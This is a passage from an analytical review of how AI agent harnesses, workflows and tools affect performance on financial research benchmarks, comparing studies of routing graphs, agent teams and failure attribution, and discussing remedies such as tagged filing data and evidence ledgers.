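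Gharzeddine and Saab tested this idea most directly, giving one model the same tools under four workflows, and found little difference in finance. But their agents seem to have rarely gone back to earlier steps when they were free to, so the result is less informative than it looks. Other studies found large differences between agents that used the same model, but those agents differed in much more than the order of their steps.

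### Four workflows

ReAct, the loop that Vals AI's agents follow, is the simplest of the four workflows. One model does everything and can repeat an earlier search at any point, but nothing prompts it to.

The other workflows split the job among three roles. A planner divides the task into subtasks. An executor uses the tools to work on one subtask at a time. When it finishes or reaches the subtask's tool-call limit, a router reads the record of what happened, updates a running summary and chooses the next subtask. GPT-4o Mini filled every role in the main experiment.

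For the Netflix question, the planner might list four subtasks: find the filings, read the repurchase tables, calculate the change and write the answer. Suppose that during the calculation the agent realises it opened the report for fiscal 2025 instead of fiscal 2024. Its options depend on the workflow:

- In a forward-only graph, the router can repeat the calculation, move on to the answer or end the task. It cannot return to the search for filings.
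- In a per-question graph, the router can go from any subtask to any other. The planner writes new subtasks for each question, along with a condition in plain English for every possible move, such as "if a filing covers the wrong year, return to the search". Four subtasks need 16 conditions, counting those for repeating a subtask.
- A shared graph allows the same moves, but the planner writes one general set of subtasks and conditions for the whole benchmark, and the router uses it for every question.

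The workflows differ less in practice than this suggests, because every executor in the main comparison had all the tools. An agent working on the calculation subtask, for example, could search EDGAR again.

### Household tasks and financial questions

Gharzeddine and Saab tried the workflows on three benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as putting a clean egg in a microwave. The agent has to open a cupboard to see what is inside, so it often has to look in several places. In TextCraft, the agent makes an item from ingredients that it may have to make first. The finance questions were the 50 public ones from the original Vals AI benchmark. They set 15 aside for building examples and tested the agents three times on the other 35.

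| Success rate | ReAct | Forward-only graph | Per-question graph | Shared graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 12.4% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| ALFWorld | 33.8% | 44.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% |
| TextCraft, medium difficulty | 82.5% | 61.0% | 50.4% | 71.5% |

Being able to return to earlier subtasks seems to have helped in ALFWorld. In one run, the agent had to put a pencil on a shelf but kept picking it up from the desk and putting it back. The router detected the loop and switched to the subtask for placing the pencil. When the agent then turned to a keychain instead, the router sent it back to the subtask for finding the pencil. The agent succeeded after 34 tool calls.

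Returning to earlier subtasks explains only part of the gain. Gharzeddine and Saab also tested a stricter forward-only graph, in which the router could not even repeat a subtask. It scored 52.2 per cent in ALFWorld, six points below the best result and 18 above ReAct. Dividing the task into parts may have helped, or the agents may have kept trying for longer. Successful runs took 28 to 35 tool calls on average with the graphs and 13 with ReAct.

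ReAct did best in TextCraft, where the recipe largely fixes the order of the steps and a router mostly adds overhead. In finance, all four scores are within five points of one another. The graphs also used more tokens. On the finance questions that both ReAct and the shared graph answered correctly, the shared graph used more than twice as many tokens as ReAct.

### How much can 35 questions show?

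Three runs of 35 questions make 105 attempts. ReAct succeeded in 13 of them and the shared graph in 16. A Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate, gives the range of underlying rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For ReAct, the observed rate is 13 ÷ 105 = 0.124, and the usual 95 per cent interval uses the constant 1.96:

Centre = (0.124 + 1.96² ÷ 210) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ 105) = 0.137

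Margin = 1.96 ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ 105) × √(0.124 × 0.876 ÷ 105 + 1.96² ÷ (4 × 105²)) = 0.063

ReAct's underlying success rate could therefore be between about 7 and 20 per cent. The same calculation for the shared graph gives about 10 to 23 per cent, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula treats 35 questions run three times as 105 separate questions. An agent that fails a question once will probably fail it again, so the second and third runs add less information than new questions would. If every question gave the same result in all three runs, the experiment would provide only as much information as 35 attempts, and the ranges would widen to about 5 to 27 per cent and 7 to 30 per cent. The correct ranges lie between these and the narrower ones. The per-question graph got five questions right in each run, which suggests that the runs were much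 alike.

The results are therefore consistent with a workflow that makes no difference and with one that adds several percentage points, which would be a large improvement on a base of 12 per cent. A study would need roughly 2,000 different questions per workflow to have a good chance of detecting a three-point gap at this success rate, or fewer if all the workflows answered the same questions. Gharzeddine and Saab accept that the differences in their finance results are not conclusive.

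### The agents rarely went back

A graph that lets an agent go back can help only if the agent does go back. The router takes control when a subtask ends, and the limits on tool calls determined how often it had to do so.

| | Total tool calls allowed | Tool calls allowed per subtask |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 75 | 15 |
| Finance | 20 | 20 |

In ALFWorld, the executor had to hand control to the router after at most 15 calls, but in finance it could use its whole budget on one subtask without the router making a decision.

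This seems to have happened often. In further runs, Gharzeddine and Saab also gave the planner summaries of earlier successes and counted how often agents returned to a subtask. When GPT-4o Mini filled every role, its successful finance runs had almost no returns with either graph, while its successful ALFWorld runs averaged about one. These counts leave out failed runs, where an agent may have gone back without success, but they show that the few correct finance answers did not depend on going back.

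Using a weak model also limits what the experiment can show. Gharzeddine and Saab mostly used GPT-4o Mini because a strong model can score so highly that a better workflow cannot raise the score further. That reason makes sense for TextCraft, where GPT-5 Mini, a newer small OpenAI model, got everything right with some of the graphs, but not for finance, where even the best agents of 2025 failed about half the questions.

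With GPT-5 Mini as executor and router, accuracy in finance rose from 17.1 to 30.5 per cent for the per-question graph and from 17.1 to 20.0 per cent for the shared graph. The agents also started to go back to earlier steps occasionally, about once in every two successful runs with the per-question graph. The per-question graph's lead, 32 correct answers to 21, is larger than any gap in the main comparison. It may be partly luck, but it could also mean that workflow matters more once the model is good enough to use it.

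### Half the failures went unexplained

Gharzeddine and Saab tested whether a stronger model would change the results by running the finance questions twice with Gemini 2.5 Pro. ReAct succeeded in 16 of 70 attempts and the shared graph in 12. This was not quite a fair test of the graph, because GPT-4o Mini, a much weaker model, was still its planner and router. The two workflows succeeded on mostly the same questions, with seven answered by both, three only by ReAct and one only by the shared graph.

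A program then labelled the failures from the stored traces. ReAct's 54 failures break down as follows.

| Label | Failures |
|---|---|
| Other or unresolved | 27 |
| Missed a source | 13 |
| Grounding mismatch | 7 |
| Went round in a loop | 5 |
| Ran out of budget or gave no final answer | 2 |

Missed sources and grounding mismatches account for 20 of the 27 failures with a specific label, which fits the suggestion that retrieval and grounding were the main limits. But another 27 failures have no specific label, and they could completely change this result. The counts also have no separate category for synthesis errors, so they cannot support the claim that synthesis was a limit too. No person checked the labels, and Gharzeddine and Saab treat them only as rough indicators.

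The label for stopping failures looks especially doubtful. Agents submitted a final answer in only 65.7 per cent of the ReAct runs. The other 24 runs ended without one, yet only two failures are labelled as stopping failures. At most eight of the 24 had used up their budget, so most must have stopped for some other reason. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because an agent that missed a source and then never answered could reasonably count as a retrieval failure. But failing to submit an answer is also a workflow failure, and it occurred in more runs than were labelled as retrieval and grounding failures combined.

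We can learn even less from the shared graph's failures, because the program left 56 of 58 unresolved, although 29 runs had ended without an answer. A third model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, succeeded in only one or two of its 70 attempts with each workflow, largely because it had trouble operating the tools.

### Teams of agents

A harness can also divide a question among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 50 questions from the same finance benchmark, probably the same public set. The table shows the average success rate for each arrangement of agents.

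| Arrangement | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 34.9% |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and the software joins their answers without comparing them | about 55% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs the agents, who also exchange some messages | 60.4% |
| Decentralised | Three agents discuss the question over several rounds | 60.9% |
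| Centralised | A coordinator assigns work to three agents, checks it and combines it | 63.1% |

These gains are far larger than any in the finance experiment by Gharzeddine and Saab. Kim and colleagues attribute them to how financial questions divide into parts. A single agent searched the news first and the filings later, and searched neither thoroughly. In a centralised team, one agent could study the filings while another read the news and a third looked at the company's operations.

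The teams also had more chances to search. Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as equal, but they allowed a single agent at most ten steps. A centralised team could run three agents for three steps each in up to five rounds, a total of 45 steps, not counting the coordinator's. Across the study's six benchmarks, centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. A single agent with 45 steps might have closed much of the gap.

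The independent agents, which never communicated, gained about 20 of the 28 points that separate a single agent from a centralised team. Most of the benefit therefore came from making several separate attempts at the question, and coordination added the rest. Joining three answers may also have raised the score simply by making the text longer.

The exact size of the gain is also uncertain. The paper's figures for centralised teams are 74.0 per cent for Google models, 63.6 for Anthropic and 79.0 for OpenAI. Each company supplied three models, so these figures should average to the overall 63 per cent, but they average 72. Single agents scored far lower in every version of the figures, so teams almost certainly did better under these limits.

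Today's agents may have less to gain from working in teams. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. On a coding benchmark where single agents averaged 52.2 per cent, every kind of team did slightly worse. The best agents now give perfect answers to more than half the questions on Vals AI's harder finance test, which would put them past the threshold. However, the threshold is uncertain because it comes from only six benchmarks, and after a correction for this, the statistical term that measures the effect most directly is no longer significant.

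Research on trading also suggests that coordination between agents helps. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews two trading systems whose return relative to risk fell by 15 to 30 per cent when their developers removed this coordination. Switching to a smaller model changed it by 5 to 8 per cent. The developers measured these results themselves, and trading profits depend heavily on luck, so the figures are weak evidence about research questions with a correct answer.

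### The same model in a different harness

*AgenticFinBench* compares complete harnesses, covering 230 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. These include every pairing of three models with three harnesses: OpenAI's Codex CLI and two other agent programs, Pi and DSH. One of its measures is the share of an answer's claims that are true but have no support in the agent's trace.

| True but unsupported claims | Codex CLI | Pi | DSH |
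|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.2% | 15.5% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3% | 1.5% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.3% | 12.2% | 46.9% |

Every model had many more unsupported claims on DSH. After adjusting for question difficulty, the choice of harness accounted for 28.6 per cent of the remaining variation in unsupported claims, and the model for 8.8 per cent. The rest came from particular pairings of model and harness, and from individual questions that departed from the usual pattern.

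The difference probably has more to do with the agent's instructions and tool use than with the order of steps. With DeepSeek, for example, the instructions in Pi told the agent to search when needed and to cite the sources it had consulted, while DSH passed on the question with only its default instructions. Claims made from memory count as unsupported, and GPT-5.6 Sol made no recorded tool call in 23.9 per cent of its answers on DSH, compared with 7.0 per cent on Codex CLI.

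The records of tool calls are not fully reliable. On Codex CLI, Claude Opus 5.5 had no recorded tool calls for 56.5 per cent of its answers, yet about 80 per cent of its claims had support in the trace, so the count must have missed some of its searches.

The harness mattered much less for overall answer quality. It explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in the quality score, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model. Averaged over the three models, answers on DSH scored about 3.5 points lower out of 100 than those on the other two harnesses. The choice of harness therefore matters most to a firm that has to check every figure.

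These percentages apply only to the three harnesses in the comparison, and a worse harness can lower scores more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 88.8 for quality on Codex CLI but 71.3 on WorkBuddy, which was not one of the three.

*Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of how an agent organises its work. It combines six models with each of five agent architectures, the software that manages an agent's instructions, memory and decisions. All 30 combinations had the same outside data and tools for four jobs: trading shares, hedging, writing investment reports and auditing.

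The auditing task has 67 cases, each based on a known company filing in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable accounting label to every figure. The agent has to check whether a reported value agrees with the figures it depends on, and must decide which records to read and in what order. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model, accuracy ranged from 15.9 to 46.8 per cent (about 11 to 31 cases), depending on the architecture. Finding the right company or year cannot explain much of this difference, because the filing was already known.

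The architecture also changed how agents failed. With some architectures, agents mostly reacted to the latest information or lost track of what they had already done. With others, they did the analysis but didn't act on it, or attempted invalid steps. These are largely workflow failures, which suggests that workflow can matter a great deal when the evidence is available.

For each of the six models, the best architecture depended on the job, and an agent's rank in one job poorly predicted its rank in another. A firm therefore cannot assume that an architecture that does well at auditing will also do well at open-ended research.

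### Order of steps, or everything else?

A workflow is only one part of a harness, so a difference between two harnesses is not necessarily a difference between workflows.

| Study | What differed between the agents | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gharzeddine and Saab | The rule for choosing the next step, and whether there was a planner and router | Executor model, tools, total tool calls |
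| Kim and colleagues | Number of agents, how they communicated, number of steps | Model, tools |
| *AgenticFinBench* | Instructions, tools and other settings | Model, questions |
| Peng and colleagues | Instructions, memory and control of steps | Model, outside tools and data |

Only Gharzeddine and Saab come close to testing the order of steps by itself. In a separate experiment on the rest of the harness, they limited each executor to some of the tools and, in most cases, five calls per subtask. With GPT-4o Mini in every role, success in finance fell from 17.1 to 5.7 per cent for the per-question graph and to 10.5 per cent for the shared graph. Both drops are larger than any difference between the four workflows in the main comparison.

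The evidence that a harness affects an agent's work is therefore strong, but there is almost none about the order of steps in open-world research. Gharzeddine and Saab may well be right that better routing cannot make up for missing or misread evidence, but they could not show this with weak agents that rarely went back to earlier steps.

A better experiment would use a current model in every role and keep the instructions, tools and total budget the same. It would return control to the router every few calls so that agents could change course. It would also include a single agent with as many steps as the largest team, to separate the benefit of a better procedure from the benefit of searching longer.

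## Measuring which step causes the failures

Suppose a firm has stored the traces of 200 failed runs and wants to know whether to spend its money on better search, better reading of tables or better analysis. It has three ways to find out:

- Labelling: a reviewer reads each trace and marks the earliest error that mattered.
- Replacement: the firm gives the agent the correct input for one step, such as the right table, and runs the question again.
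- Separate scoring: a grader marks the figures, the formula, the calculation and the final answer one by one.

These procedures count different things, so they can give different results for the same agent.

### Labelling the error that mattered

The first mistake in an agent's run may be harmless. An agent might open the wrong Netflix filing, notice, go back for the right one and then divide by the wrong total. *ReCast* (2026), a paper on tracing faults in agents' runs, calls a step a "decisive error" if correcting the agent's action there, with all earlier steps unchanged, and letting the agent continue would make the failed run succeed. It defines the root cause as the earliest decisive error.

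Reviewers usually have to imagine the rerun, so labelling is a matter of judgement. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the work as expensive, inconsistent and often ambiguous. Language models are cheaper but unreliable. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reports that their best accuracy in finding the exact step is about 14 per cent on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs. Naming the type of error should be easier, but the result is a reason to be careful with labels that no person has checked, such as those of Guan and colleagues.

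The definition also fails when a run contains two separate errors. Suppose an agent reads the wrong year's revenue and would use the wrong formula even with the right revenue. Correcting only one error would still leave the run a failure, so neither error is decisive. A reviewer will probably blame the revenue error because it came first and leave the formula error uncounted.

Shah instead divides the blame using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method averages the difference each correction makes over every possible order of corrections. In this example, whichever correction comes second turns failure into success. Each correction comes second in half of the orders, so each error gets half the blame. However, the method needs many reruns.

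### One retrieval failure in 50

For *Mint-Agent*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had researchers with backgrounds in both finance and AI label traces by hand. The traces came from models including Mint-Cu, a small model the team had trained for financial research. Mint-Cu answered the 50 public questions from version 1.1 of Vals AI's benchmark once and the 27 public questions from version 2 three times.

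| Share of all runs | v1.1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 42.0% |
| Omitted answer | 18% | 7.9% |
| Evidence extraction | 2% | 18.5% |
| Misunderstood task | 2% | 7.9% |
| Retrieval | 2% | Small |
| Calculation | 2% | Small |

These percentages are shares of all runs, including correct ones. On v1.1, Mint-Cu failed 16 questions. Nine of these (56 per cent) were omitted answers and one (6 per cent) was a retrieval failure. On v2, it failed 47 of 81 runs, and evidence extraction caused about 15 of those failures (32 per cent). The 7.9 per cent figures should probably be 7.4, because 7.9 per cent of 81 is not close to a whole number.

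Wang and colleagues describe the omissions as cases where the model did useful work but did not turn it into a final response. Some of these answers may only have been incomplete, since the grading required an answer to pass every check. Better search would not have helped in either case.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that retrieval is the main bottleneck. On an earlier version of the same public questions, Gharzeddine and Saab's program had attributed a quarter of one agent's failures to missed sources. But one failure in 50 is consistent with an underlying rate of up to about 10 per cent. Mint-Cu's training also included long searches for financial evidence, and the researchers don't report how often two reviewers agreed on a label.

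The measurement also depends on where reviewers draw the line between retrieval and extraction failures. In an extraction failure, the agent reaches the source but does not pick out the right fact with the right scope. If the agent opened the right 10-K but never saw the relevant page, one reviewer might call that an extraction failure and another a retrieval failure.

### Handing over the correct evidence

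Replacement avoids some of this judgement because the agent runs again. In *FinTradeBench*, Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tried replacement with seven models on 400 questions about companies in the NASDAQ-100 share index. Some questions depend on company accounts, some on "trading signals" calculated from past share prices and volumes, and some on both.

In the ordinary version of the test, a model received a full set of ready-made indicators, such as return on assets or price momentum, plus passages from filings where relevant, and had to work out which ones mattered. In the gold-evidence version, it received only the indicators an expert had chosen as sufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, and the score is the average of the four marks.

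| Model | All indicators | Gold evidence | Gain | Still short of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.91 | 3.47 | 0.57 | 1.53 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 3.38 | 3.69 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.53 | 4.19 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Phi-4 | 3.68 | 4.06 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.72 | 3.98 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.34 | 4.52 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.69 | 4.88 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

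The gains were larger on the trading questions, from about 0.33 points on a 1-to-5 scale for GPT-5.4 Mini to more than 0.9 for Phi-4. These gains are roughly 8 to 23 per cent of the scale's range.

GPT-5.4 Mini's score on trading questions rose from 4.44 to 4.77. The 0.33-point gain is an estimate of what better evidence selection could add. On this reading, evidence selection accounts for a little under 60 per cent of the model's shortfall, and the remaining 0.23 points are lost in later steps, such as interpreting the indicators and explaining the conclusion.

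That share is only approximate. Some of the remaining 0.23 points may reflect a judge that rarely gives full marks. The gain may also overstate the effect of evidence selection, because the expert's choice of indicators reveals part of the method. Similarly, giving an agent the two Netflix repurchase tables would reveal that it should compare share counts from two filings.

The models had the relevant indicators in both versions, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they find documents. In a separate experiment with six models, Agrawal and colleagues compared answers from memory with answers based on retrieved material. Retrieval raised scores on trading questions by 0.23 to 0.46 points. On questions about company accounts, the change ranged from −0.14 to +0.14, and was statistically reliable for only one model. The researchers suggest that models have more trouble choosing and combining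 facts from accounts than accessing them.

### Scoring each step

*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) uses all three procedures on the same benchmark. The benchmark's 3,350 questions ask for financial indicators, such as IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets between 2019 and 2021. To answer that question, an agent has to know the formula, find six figures, calculate three ratios and report the smallest. The benchmark scores the formula, the data, the calculation and the final answer separately.

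Most models scored above 70 per cent on formulas but about 40 points lower on data. The best final-answer score was about 40 per cent.

The researchers then gave the formula and the raw data to the three strongest agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-Max. Scores on company and economic indicators generally rose above 80 per cent and often approached 100. Scores on technical indicators, which are calculated from long series of share prices, stayed much lower on the harder questions. Calculating these indicators is a serious obstacle on those questions even with perfect data.

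Finally, they labelled the first error in 300 failed runs, 100 from each agent. The first error was a data error in 87.7 per cent of the runs, a formula error in 8.6 per cent and a calculation error in 2.7 per cent. In the remaining 1.0 per cent, the agent returned the wrong quantity, such as an intermediate value.

All three procedures point to data as the main problem, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. But "data" includes both finding a figure and reading it. The largest type of data error, at 50.1 per cent of all failures, appears in the paper's table as "incorrect data retrieval" and in its text as "incorrect data extraction". Yang and colleagues list choosing the wrong table entry and mixing reporting periods as common problems. If the agent had the right filing open, these are failures of grounding. The rerun cannot separate finding from reading either, because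 it supplied the figures themselves.

### The derivation and the answer

*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) grades both an agent's final answer and its derivation, the whole route from sources to result. Finance professionals wrote the 928 questions and an average of 17 checks for each. Two language models apply the checks to the agent's visible trace, including its tool calls and calculations. The table shows four of the ten models tested.

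| Model | Derivation score | Final answers correct | Runs with a clean setup | Calculation score after a clean setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% | 368 | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% | 440 | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% | 282 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% | 181 | 84.1% |

The derivation score is higher partly because it gives partial credit. It can also rank models differently than final-answer accuracy does. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro got more final answers right than Gemini 3 Flash but had a lower derivation score.

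In runs that passed every check on retrieving figures and defining the method, nine of the ten models scored between 84 and 88 per cent on calculation. When all runs were counted, calculation looked like the models' weakest stage.

As in FinFIRST, an agent that uses a wrong input also loses the points for later steps. One question is how fast recurring revenue at Udemy Business, an online training service, would grow if all customers renewed at the 97 per cent rate of large customers. An agent that used the actual rate for all customers, 93 per cent, would earn at most 4 of the 27 points for calculation, even if its arithmetic were perfect.

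Looking only at clean setups removes this effect but introduces another. Agents probably reach a clean setup more often on easier questions, so the 84 to 88 per cent may be too high for the rest. Results varied far more between questions than between models. The researchers call the result descriptive rather than causal.

The number of clean setups may also depend on how much of its work an agent shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave better answers than Gemini 3 Flash but had far fewer clean setups.

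Scoring by stage can also hide workflow failures. Kimi K2.6 used all 50 steps without submitting an answer in 33 per cent of its runs. An agent that runs out of steps loses the points for every stage it didn't reach, including calculations it might have done correctly.

### What a rerun can and cannot prove

A hypothetical example shows how to use the three procedures together. An agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The firm reruns all 100 with gold evidence, and the agent gets 80 right. We assume that the gold evidence never turns a right answer into a wrong one and that luck plays no part.

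With gold evidence, 20 answers changed from wrong to right, so poor evidence alone had caused those failures. The agent still failed the other 20 questions, so each of those has a problem in a later step.

The rerun doesn't show whether the agent had the right evidence for the last 20 questions the first time. Evidence was therefore the first error in at least 20 of the 40 failures, and in as many as 40 if the agent had the right evidence for none of those questions. So the result doesn't mean that evidence caused half of the failures and later steps caused the other half.

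To get a single estimate, we can assume the agent finds the right evidence equally often whether or not it can handle the later steps. With gold evidence, it can answer 80 questions. It answered 60 of those unaided, so it found the right evidence for 75 per cent of them. At the same rate, it would have found the right evidence for 15 of the 20 questions it cannot answer even with gold evidence, and missed it for the other five.

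| | Later steps right | Later steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right evidence | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong or missing evidence | 20 | 5 |

A reviewer who labels only the earliest error in each failure would attribute 25 failures to evidence and 15 to later steps. Five of those 25 also have a later-step problem, so this method misses a quarter of the agent's 20 later-step problems. Better evidence alone would fix 20 questions, better analysis alone would fix 15, and the other five need both.

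Questions that are hard to research are often hard to analyse too, so more than five would probably have both problems. The firm can find out how many do by reading the original traces of the 20 questions that still fail and checking whether the agent had the right figures.

Adding a run in which the agent receives the right filings but not the figures can also separate failures to find documents from failures to read them. If the agent gets 66 questions right in that run, document search accounts for six of the 20 failures that better evidence would fix. Finding and reading the figures in them accounts for the other 14.

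Real agents' answers vary from run to run, so some would change from wrong to right without any help. The firm should run the agent several times unaided and several times with the gold evidence, then compare the averages.

### Does the main cause change as models improve?

If models get better at setup, later steps could become the main cause of failure even if models perform those steps no worse than before. Suppose an agent succeeds 86 per cent of the time once its setup is clean, in line with the results in *BIGFINANCEBENCH*. If it reaches a clean setup on 50 of 100 questions, it has 50 setup failures and seven later ones. If that rises to 90 questions, it has ten setup failures and about 13 later ones.

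There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Mint-Cu's main problem changed from omitted answers on v1.1 to evidence extraction on v2, but the model was the same, and the change came from the questions. Retrieval was not the main problem on either version.

The gold-evidence test compares models on the same questions, but the result depends on whether one measures gains in points or as a share of the gap to full marks. GPT-5.4 Mini gained only 0.19 points overall, compared with 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that choosing evidence is less of a problem for better models. The shares suggest the opposite. GPT-5.4 Mini started only 0.31 points short of full marks, so gold evidence closed about 60 per cent of its gap, compared with 27 per cent of Llama's.

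Comparing studies is even harder, because they use different tools, questions and definitions of retrieval. Labelling each failure by its first error also biases the count toward early steps, whichever model is tested.

Recent agents seem to have less trouble finding the right document than getting the right figure out of it. Mint-Cu's results support this most directly, and the common errors in *FinDeepIndicator* fit it too. None of these studies shows that synthesis has become the main cause of failure. However, most questions in *FinDeepIndicator* have a standard formula, so they would provide little evidence about the takeover and valuation questions on which agents score worst.

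## Changes to tools and procedures that reduce failures

Agents often open the right filing but take the wrong figure from it. One remedy is to supply the figures in a form that is harder to misread. The XBRL tags in American companies' financial statements record each figure's accounting label, unit, period and company, so an agent that reads the tags does not have to work out from a heading whether a column is in thousands or millions.

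### Tagged data instead of page text

In *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, Du and Tang (2025) ran a controlled comparison with 432 questions about 97 filings. Each question asked for total assets, net income or one of three simple ratios. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, answered every question several times, with the evidence in a different form each time. An answer counted only if the value and unit were right and the citations covered every input.

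| What the model received | Contained all the needed facts | Correct and supported |
|---|---|---|
| Passages found by keyword search | 82.4% | 47.2% |
| Passages from a search that keeps table rows intact | 83.6% | 58.8% |
| Tagged facts found by keyword search | 97.7% | 82.4% |
| All of the filing's tagged facts | 100% | 94.2% |
| Only the needed facts, as text | 100% | 99.5% |
| Only the needed facts, as tagged data | 100% | 99.6% |

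The last two rows show that the format itself hardly matters. Tags improve retrieval by making a fact easy to find, and grounding by keeping it attached to its row, column and period.

The second row shows a drawback of keeping table rows intact. With ordinary passages, the models declined to answer 22.5 per cent of the questions even though the facts were available, and gave a wrong value or calculation for 8.0 per cent. Keeping the rows intact improved accuracy and cut refusals to 3.4 per cent, but it more than doubled the share of wrong values or calculations, to 17.5 per cent.

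Tags suit these questions unusually well. They help much less with footnote caveats, takeover terms and adjusted figures that companies define themselves, and agents score worst on questions that depend on such details. Du and Tang also found standardised data for only 85 per cent of the annual reports filed in 2025, compared with 99 per cent of the quarterly ones, partly because the tagging rules do not cover every filer in the same way.

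Share prices need a different source, but here too a model does better with supplied data than from memory. In *FinVeriQA*, the small model Mistral-7B gave the current prices of ten shares from memory and was wrong by 210 per cent on average. Given live quotes, it got all ten right.

### Telling the agent where to look

Search filters for company, form and period help at an earlier step, when the system chooses a document. In Kobeissi and Langlais's test, restricting an embedding search to the correct filing raised the share of right pages it found from 34 to 60 per cent. In *FinVeriQA*, the share of questions with a correct passage among the top five results rose from 56 to 76 per cent, partly because the search now covered only the company's latest annual report. The four search methods in that test then scored within two points of one another.

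A filter can also exclude the right document. A "latest annual report" filter would miss both reports that the Netflix question needs. The *FinVeriQA* prototype had a related fault, because it stored the "latest" filing indefinitely and would not have detected a newer one.

Date filters on web searches are unreliable. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 86 investment research assignments, each with a cut-off date after which the agent should know nothing. One agent searched for pages from before 24 March 2026 and received a July page with Tesla's second-quarter deliveries, the figure it was supposed to forecast. With ordinary web search, GPT-6 Astra received material dated after the cut-off in 49 of the 86 assignments.

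Their alternative is a database of 3.4 million document versions, each stamped with the time it became available. The search, reading and download tools block anything later than the cut-off. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 62.1 out of 100 with this database and 58.5 with the public web, while GPT-6 Astra scored about 68 with both. The agents on the web could see some of the outcomes they had to forecast, so the comparison probably understates the value of the database. Its main benefit may be that an answer about what investors knew in March uses only information available to them in March. The drawback is the work of collecting and dating 1.5 terabytes of documents and keeping them up to date.

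A ranked list of sources requires far fewer resources. It might put a company's own filings first, then its press releases, then professional databases and finally news articles. In *Mint-Agent*, Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent needed Chart Industries' share price before Baker Hughes offered to buy the company. The agent treated several ambiguous pages only as leads until it found the price, $171.65, in the proxy statement sent to shareholders.

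One successful run does not show how often ranking sources by authority helps. The ranking fails when the most authoritative source is wrong, as in the Treasury table whose rows did not add up to its printed total.

### Keeping a ledger of the evidence

An agent that takes dozens of steps collects more text than its model can process at once. If the harness shortens older text, a figure can lose the heading or note that explained it. To avoid this, the harness in *Mint-Agent* keeps an evidence ledger outside the model's context.

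After each successful tool call, the harness adds the result to the ledger as short records. It logs failed searches separately, so that the agent does not treat a source it could not open as evidence that the company did not disclose the information. Before the next step, the harness gives the model the question, the records that seem relevant, a summary of the plan and open questions, and the most recent steps in full. The other records stay in the ledger until the agent needs them.

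For the Netflix question, one record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Netflix |
| Measure | Shares repurchased |
| Value and unit | 1,165,827 shares |
| Period | October to December 2024 |
| Scope | Whole company, before the 2025 share split |
| Source | Form 10-K for fiscal 2024, filed 27 January 2025 |
| Location | "Company Purchases of Equity Securities", total |
| Status | Page opened successfully, with the time of access |

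The record's period and unit help prevent grounding errors. Its scope can also prevent a synthesis error, because an agent that compares the record with one marked "after the share split" has a reason to adjust the figures first.

A ledger also makes mistakes easier to fix. In another run, an agent had to estimate whether the chipmaker TSMC's revenue for the first quarter of 2025 would miss the company's forecast. Over 37 steps, it ran into blocked filings, opened pages for the wrong quarter and averaged past growth over the wrong years. After correcting the years, it could redo the calculation from the monthly revenue already in the ledger. It estimated revenue of NT$825,110 million, NT$8,010 million below the midpoint of the forecast.

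Wang and colleagues also trained Mint-Ag, a larger model than Mint-Cu. Mint-Ag came first or tied for first on all four of their agent tests.

| Test | Mint-Ag | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v1.1, 50 public questions | 76.0% | 72.0% (DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Cursor with Composer 2.5) |
| Finance Agent v2, 27 public questions | 60.5% | 56.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FinSearchComp, historical lookups | 89.0% | 81.7% (Cursor with Grok 4.5) |
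| FinSearchComp, complex investigations | 54.1% | 54.1% (Codex with GPT-5.6) |

The first two leads are two questions out of 50 and three runs out of 81. More importantly, Wang and colleagues ran both Finance Agent tests in Vals AI's own harness, so those scores reflect the model and its training, not the ledger. Mint-Ag used the ledger on FinSearchComp, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, but the team did not run it without the ledger for comparison. The only experiment that isolates one part of the system tests how the team merged two specialised models into one.

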